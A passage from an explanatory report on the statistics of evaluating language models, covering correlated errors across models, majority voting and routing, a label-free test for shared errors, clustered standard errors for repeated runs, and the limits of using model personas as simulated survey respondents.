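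The format of the questions strongly affects how often every model in a group is wrong. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options, gave the questions to 18 models, and had a panel of five models grade the replies. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. As with the Colombian questions, when there are only a few options, at least one model in a large group can pick the right answer by luck.

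Unanimous rejection can also be harmful in itself. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had ranked them at random. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because some applicants are a poor match for the job. But applying to more employers helps an applicant much less when the models agree.

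Even when at least one model would answer correctly, it is hard to predict which one. On a mix of easier benchmarks, a perfect router, choosing among 15 models for each question, would have scored 96.7%, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. Chen tested four actual routers. The most successful achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could easily be chance, and two did worse than always using the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini given a description of each model's strengths, chose that same model for every question.

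### How much a lower correlation helps

For two models, error rates and correlation do determine the shared error exactly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

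p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Halving both models' error rates removes more than half of their shared error, even if the correlation stays at 0.36, whereas lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a fifth.

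Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations on 15 open models from five families, including Llama and Qwen. They trained probes to read each model's verdict on a claim from the model's internal states. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for models from different families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

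This is partly because two of the families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families lowered shared error by about one point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

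### Contradictions without an answer key

The formula requires labelled claims, which users often don't have. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that can prove some shared errors without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on their shared error.

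Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they both also accept the true claim. The test then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, but the actual rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both models do this, their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to measure from unlabelled verdicts how often two models make this error together. The test is therefore least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, since nearly all their shared errors will be consistent.

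Models tend to say yes too often, which produces many easy contradictions. After a correction for this tendency, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

A user also has to write pairs of statements that cannot both be true. If Smith and Jones wrote a book together, "Smith wrote the book" and "Jones wrote the book" could both be true, and the test would count two correct answers as a proven error.

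### Where mixing does help

Mixing models works best when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three samples from a strong model with one sample from each of three models of similar accuracy, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the single model's samples and 0.42 for the mixture. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three samples from the single model are equivalent to 1.15 independent votes, and three from the mixture are equivalent to 1.63. The mixture scored higher in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, its advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

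The result reversed when the models were not matched in accuracy. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models, ranging from cheap to leading. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the majority vote averaged 10 points below the group's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

Giving more accurate models more weight is a natural remedy. For independent voters choosing between two options, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This formula would give Gemini about seven times the weight of Command R, based on their accuracies in the Colombian test. Manrique and colleagues tried only equal votes, so their results don't support their claim that no method without labels could recover more of the correct answers.

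Weights can also account for correlation between the models' errors. Suppose three models make numerical errors of the same typical size. Two come from one family and have an error correlation of 0.9, while the third has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them. A plain average has 62% of a single model's error variance. The best weights give the two related models 26% each and the third 48%, which lowers the variance to 59%. The improvement is small because the plain average already includes the third model.

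Learned weights had a larger effect on Douven's pooled forecasts, but they closed little of the gap between Kohli's panel of judges and independent voters. Learning weights also requires questions with known answers, and a user with enough of those could identify the best single model instead.

Disagreement between models can reveal errors even when voting doesn't improve the answer. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the less accurate of two probes disagreed with the better one on about 40% of the better one's errors, so a user who checked every disagreement would find those errors and miss the rest. The proportion can be higher for particular models and questions. For example, Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors.

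In the Colombian results, all fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. On the remaining questions, the majority was right 77% to 79% of the time. If a law firm had a lawyer review only the split votes, the lawyer would still have to check about two thirds of the questions, but would catch nearly all of the majority's errors.

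## Counting runs as if they were separate subjects

Researchers who study language models can mistake repetition for evidence, like a user who trusts a large majority of repeated answers. If a researcher asks one model 100 questions ten times each, the 1,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 1,000 different questions. Social scientists face a similar problem when they use one model to simulate 1,000 survey respondents.

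### A thousand answers to a hundred questions

Suppose a researcher draws n questions at random from a large pool and runs a model K times on each. The score is the share of all nK answers that are correct. Chance affects this score both through the draw, which may include unusually many easy questions, and through the runs, which may produce more correct answers than the model would average on those questions.

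On question q, the average of K runs varies around p_q, the model's chance of being right, with a variance of p_q(1 − p_q)/K. The value of p_q also varies from question to question. Call its variance V_between, and call the average of p_q(1 − p_q) V_within. The two sources of variance add up, and averaging over n independently drawn questions divides the total by n:

variance of the score = (V_between + V_within / K) / n.

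More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

In the earlier model, with 70 easier and 30 harder questions per hundred, V_between is 0.103 and V_within is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.111. With 100 questions and ten runs each, the variance of the measured accuracy is (0.103 + 0.0111)/100 = 0.00114, so the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. A researcher who treated the 1,000 answers as if they came from separate questions would get a standard error of √(0.214/1,000), or 1.5 points. A 95% interval based on that smaller figure would contain the model's true accuracy on the pool only about 60% of the time.

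| Questions | Runs on each | Standard error if every answer counts separately | Correct standard error for the whole pool | Correct standard error for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | No limit | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The last column gives the standard error when the questions tested are the only ones of interest, as when a company wants to know how well a model handles the 100 questions in its own customer-service manual. V_between then drops out, and the standard error for ten runs is 1.1 points. The naive figure of 1.5 is therefore too large for a claim about the manual, although it is too small for a claim about the whole pool of questions.

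*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, draws the same distinction. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the variation between and within questions separately. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions, so extra runs would improve the table estimate less.

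### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to language-model testing. Answers that belong together form a cluster, and the calculation treats the clusters, rather than the answers, as independent. For a test with N answers in total, where s is the score of one answer and s̄ is the overall average, the clustered standard error is

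(1/N) · √( Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄))² ).

If the 69% model gets a question right in all ten runs, each run is 0.31 above the average. Counted separately, the runs contribute 10 × 0.31² = 0.96 to the sum of squares. As a cluster, they contribute (10 × 0.31)² = 9.6, ten times as much. If the runs on a question disagree, their deviations partly cancel and the cluster contributes less. If every question has the same number of runs, a researcher can get essentially the same result by averaging the runs on each question and then calculating an ordinary standard error from those averages.

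Miller found that clustered standard errors could be about three times as large as naive ones. This difference came from DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, so the clusters were passages. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, wrongly attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. Repeated runs can have an equally large effect, though. At the median correlation of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, twelve runs per problem would make the correct standard error three times the naive one.

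Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so V_within falls to 0, but V_between rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and the researcher can no longer reduce it by averaging more runs.

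Repeated runs can be very useful when averaged correctly, especially for comparing two models on the same questions. Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one run per question, the two models' true scores must differ by about 13 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten runs per question, a difference of about 7.5 points is enough. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited runs could not reduce the detectable difference below 6.6 points, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 970 questions.

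When new questions are available, spending a fixed number of answers on them is usually better than repeating the same questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to weigh the numbers of questions and runs against their cost. It also recommends varied questions, because they are less likely to share a quirk that affects the result.

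Even a correctly clustered interval can describe the wrong quantity. Engineers at the job site Indeed simulated a model with 70% accuracy, using 200 inputs and five runs on each. When they resampled whole inputs with all their runs, 95.2% of the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy, but none did when they kept only the most common of the five answers to each input. Those intervals described the accuracy of a five-run vote, which was higher than that of a single run in this simulation.

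The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the test itself. Indeed found that asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on biology questions by 17.4 points, with an interval of 14.8 to 19.9. But the scoring software could not read an answer in 31% of the step-by-step replies, compared with 2% of the direct ones, and it marked all of these wrong. Much of the apparent effect may therefore have come from formatting, and more runs would have narrowed the interval without fixing the scoring problem.

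### Simulated survey respondents

Pollsters have a strong incentive to replace people with model runs. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2025). Verasight describes a popular method in which pollsters give a model a real person's demographic and political traits and ask how that person would answer.

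*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites an early example of how misleading the results can be. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo descriptions of 7,530 people who took part in the American National Election Study in 2016 or 2020. The model answered 30 times for each person, rating 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which produced 3.6 million ratings.

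The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but they varied too little. To see how this would affect study planning, the political scientists used each set of ratings to calculate how many people a survey would need to detect whether supporters of each party had come to favour their own side more strongly since 2012.

| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Increase since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
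| Standard deviation | 31.4 points | 16.1 points |
| People needed for a 99% chance of detecting the increase | about 300 | 33 |

The number of people needed is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the increase. The simulation's smaller standard deviation cut the calculated number by a factor of 3.8, and its exaggerated increase cut it by another factor of 2.6. A researcher who trusted the simulation would have recruited about a tenth of the people required.

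The simulated data were also unreliable on how opinions relate to traits such as age, income and party. In statistical models fitted to the ratings, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those for real people, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The political scientists repeated a simpler version of the prompt in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, and got less extreme ratings than in April, a change that thirty runs per person on a single date could not have revealed.

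### Tests with newer models

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tried to reproduce an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. For every rating, Hoq and Weninger gave a model the headline, the label if the person had seen one, and a description of the person that included their political affiliation. They then analysed the models' ratings in the same way as the human ones.

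| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much higher people rated headlines that favoured their own side than those that favoured the other | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Variation explained by the labels (partial η²) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on both measures, so a strong model can sometimes approximate human results well. But a researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that people don't favour headlines from their own side and that the labels have a very large effect. The analysis would still have included 522 "participants", and its error bars would not have reflected the difference in results between models.

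Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to 0, so two simulated participants with the same description should give the same rating to the same headline under the same condition. Adding more such participants would make the results more statistically significant without adding information. The comparison with real people is therefore more informative than the significance tests on the models' ratings.

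The study compared average effects and did not test whether the models' answers were as varied as people's. Earlier replications that Hoq and Weninger summarize also found better agreement on the direction of effects than on their size. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but the effects were often larger than in people. It also produced significant results where the original studies had found none.

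Other recent tests have been less favourable. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the data journalist G. Elliott Morris had compared 1,500 real people with 1,500 respondents simulated by OpenAI models, and that the models reflected people's views very poorly. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff later used questions from other researchers to compare 2,000 US adults with a matched simulated sample. The simulation failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political topics. Verasight, which published both studies, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 software-engineering researchers also found no compelling evidence that language models can accurately simulate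 human participants.

### Why a thousand personas are not a thousand people

In a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people, one person's unusual opinions have little effect on the overall result. When a model simulates the answers of a described character, called a persona, those answers depend on what the model has learned about people of that kind. If the model is wrong about older rural voters, the error affects every persona of that kind.

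Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy, but a model's personas support it 68% of the time. With 1,000 personas, the usual 95% interval runs from 65% to 71%, and adding more would only narrow it around the wrong value, as with the bridge estimates. A random sample of 38 people would also have a typical error of about 8 points, so for this question, no number of personas would give a more accurate estimate than about 38 randomly sampled people. Real surveys also have biases, especially when response rates are low.

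Lin separates three units that are easy to confuse in such studies. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as a session, a prompt or a model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher runs each of several models 20 times and compares the models' averages, each model counts once. Treating the individual responses as independent participants is what biologists and psychologists call pseudoreplication.

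Suppose a researcher asks five models the same moral question 200 times each, and the models answer yes 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% of the time. The average is 56%. The 95% confidence interval is 53% to 59% if the researcher treats all 1,000 answers as independent, but 41% to 71% if the researcher treats each model as one subject.

Even the wider interval assumes that the five models are a random sample from a larger group. Milička (2024) points out in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that models are not independent of each other, because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on text from older models. The usual corrections for clustering are unreliable with fewer than five models, and Lin advises treating comparisons of so few as descriptions of those models only.

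### When runs are the right data

Repeated runs are legitimate data when the study is about the model itself. A developer may want to know how often a model gives dangerous advice in reply to one medical question. If it does so in 30 of 1,000 runs, the rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. The analysis doesn't need to account for clustering, because the claim is only about that model, prompt and temperature. The claim that a language model can solve a problem needs even less data, since one model that solves it is enough.

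Runs with the same prompt are independent for that prompt, but they provide no information about other prompts. Milička writes that such runs are not independent, because they all come from the same distribution, but is still right to conclude that a researcher who uses varied personas on one model can generalize to that model, with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts.

Lin also recommends repeated runs to check how stable a model's score is on a psychological test. A researcher might repeat the test until the 95% interval extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. This measures how stable the score is under one wording, but not under others.

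Simulating people with a model requires more evidence than describing the model's behaviour. In the review of psychological research cited earlier, Lin argues that the outputs must reproduce the relevant human answers or experimental effects, and keep doing so when the researcher changes the prompt format and the task.

### What a paper should report

A paper should give the number of models, prompts, questions and runs separately, because a total such as "10,000 responses" could describe very different experiments. It should also state which of these the error bar covers, and the right choice depends on the paper's claim. Under the conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors are already asked to state which sources of variability their error bars capture.

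| Claim about | What to count as independent | What more runs cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answers to one prompt | Runs | How it answers other prompts |
| One model on a fixed set of questions | Runs, analysed separately for each question | How it does on other questions |
| One model on questions of a certain kind | Questions | Whether the chosen questions were unusually easy |
| One model under different wordings | Prompts | Whether the chosen wording was unusual |
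| Language models in general | Models | How other models behave |
| A human population | People | Whether the model's answers match theirs |

When several of these vary in one study, the analysis has to account for each. Lin recommends reporting the number of clusters and the correlation within them, so readers can see how much the repeated answers added.

Readers also need the exact model version, settings and prompts. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 18 software-engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five could be fully reproduced.

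For the test of 100 questions, a complete result might read: "The model scored 69%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for questions from the same pool. We used one model, one prompt, 100 questions and ten runs per question." Readers can then see that the error bar covers variation from drawing different questions, but not from changing the prompt or model.
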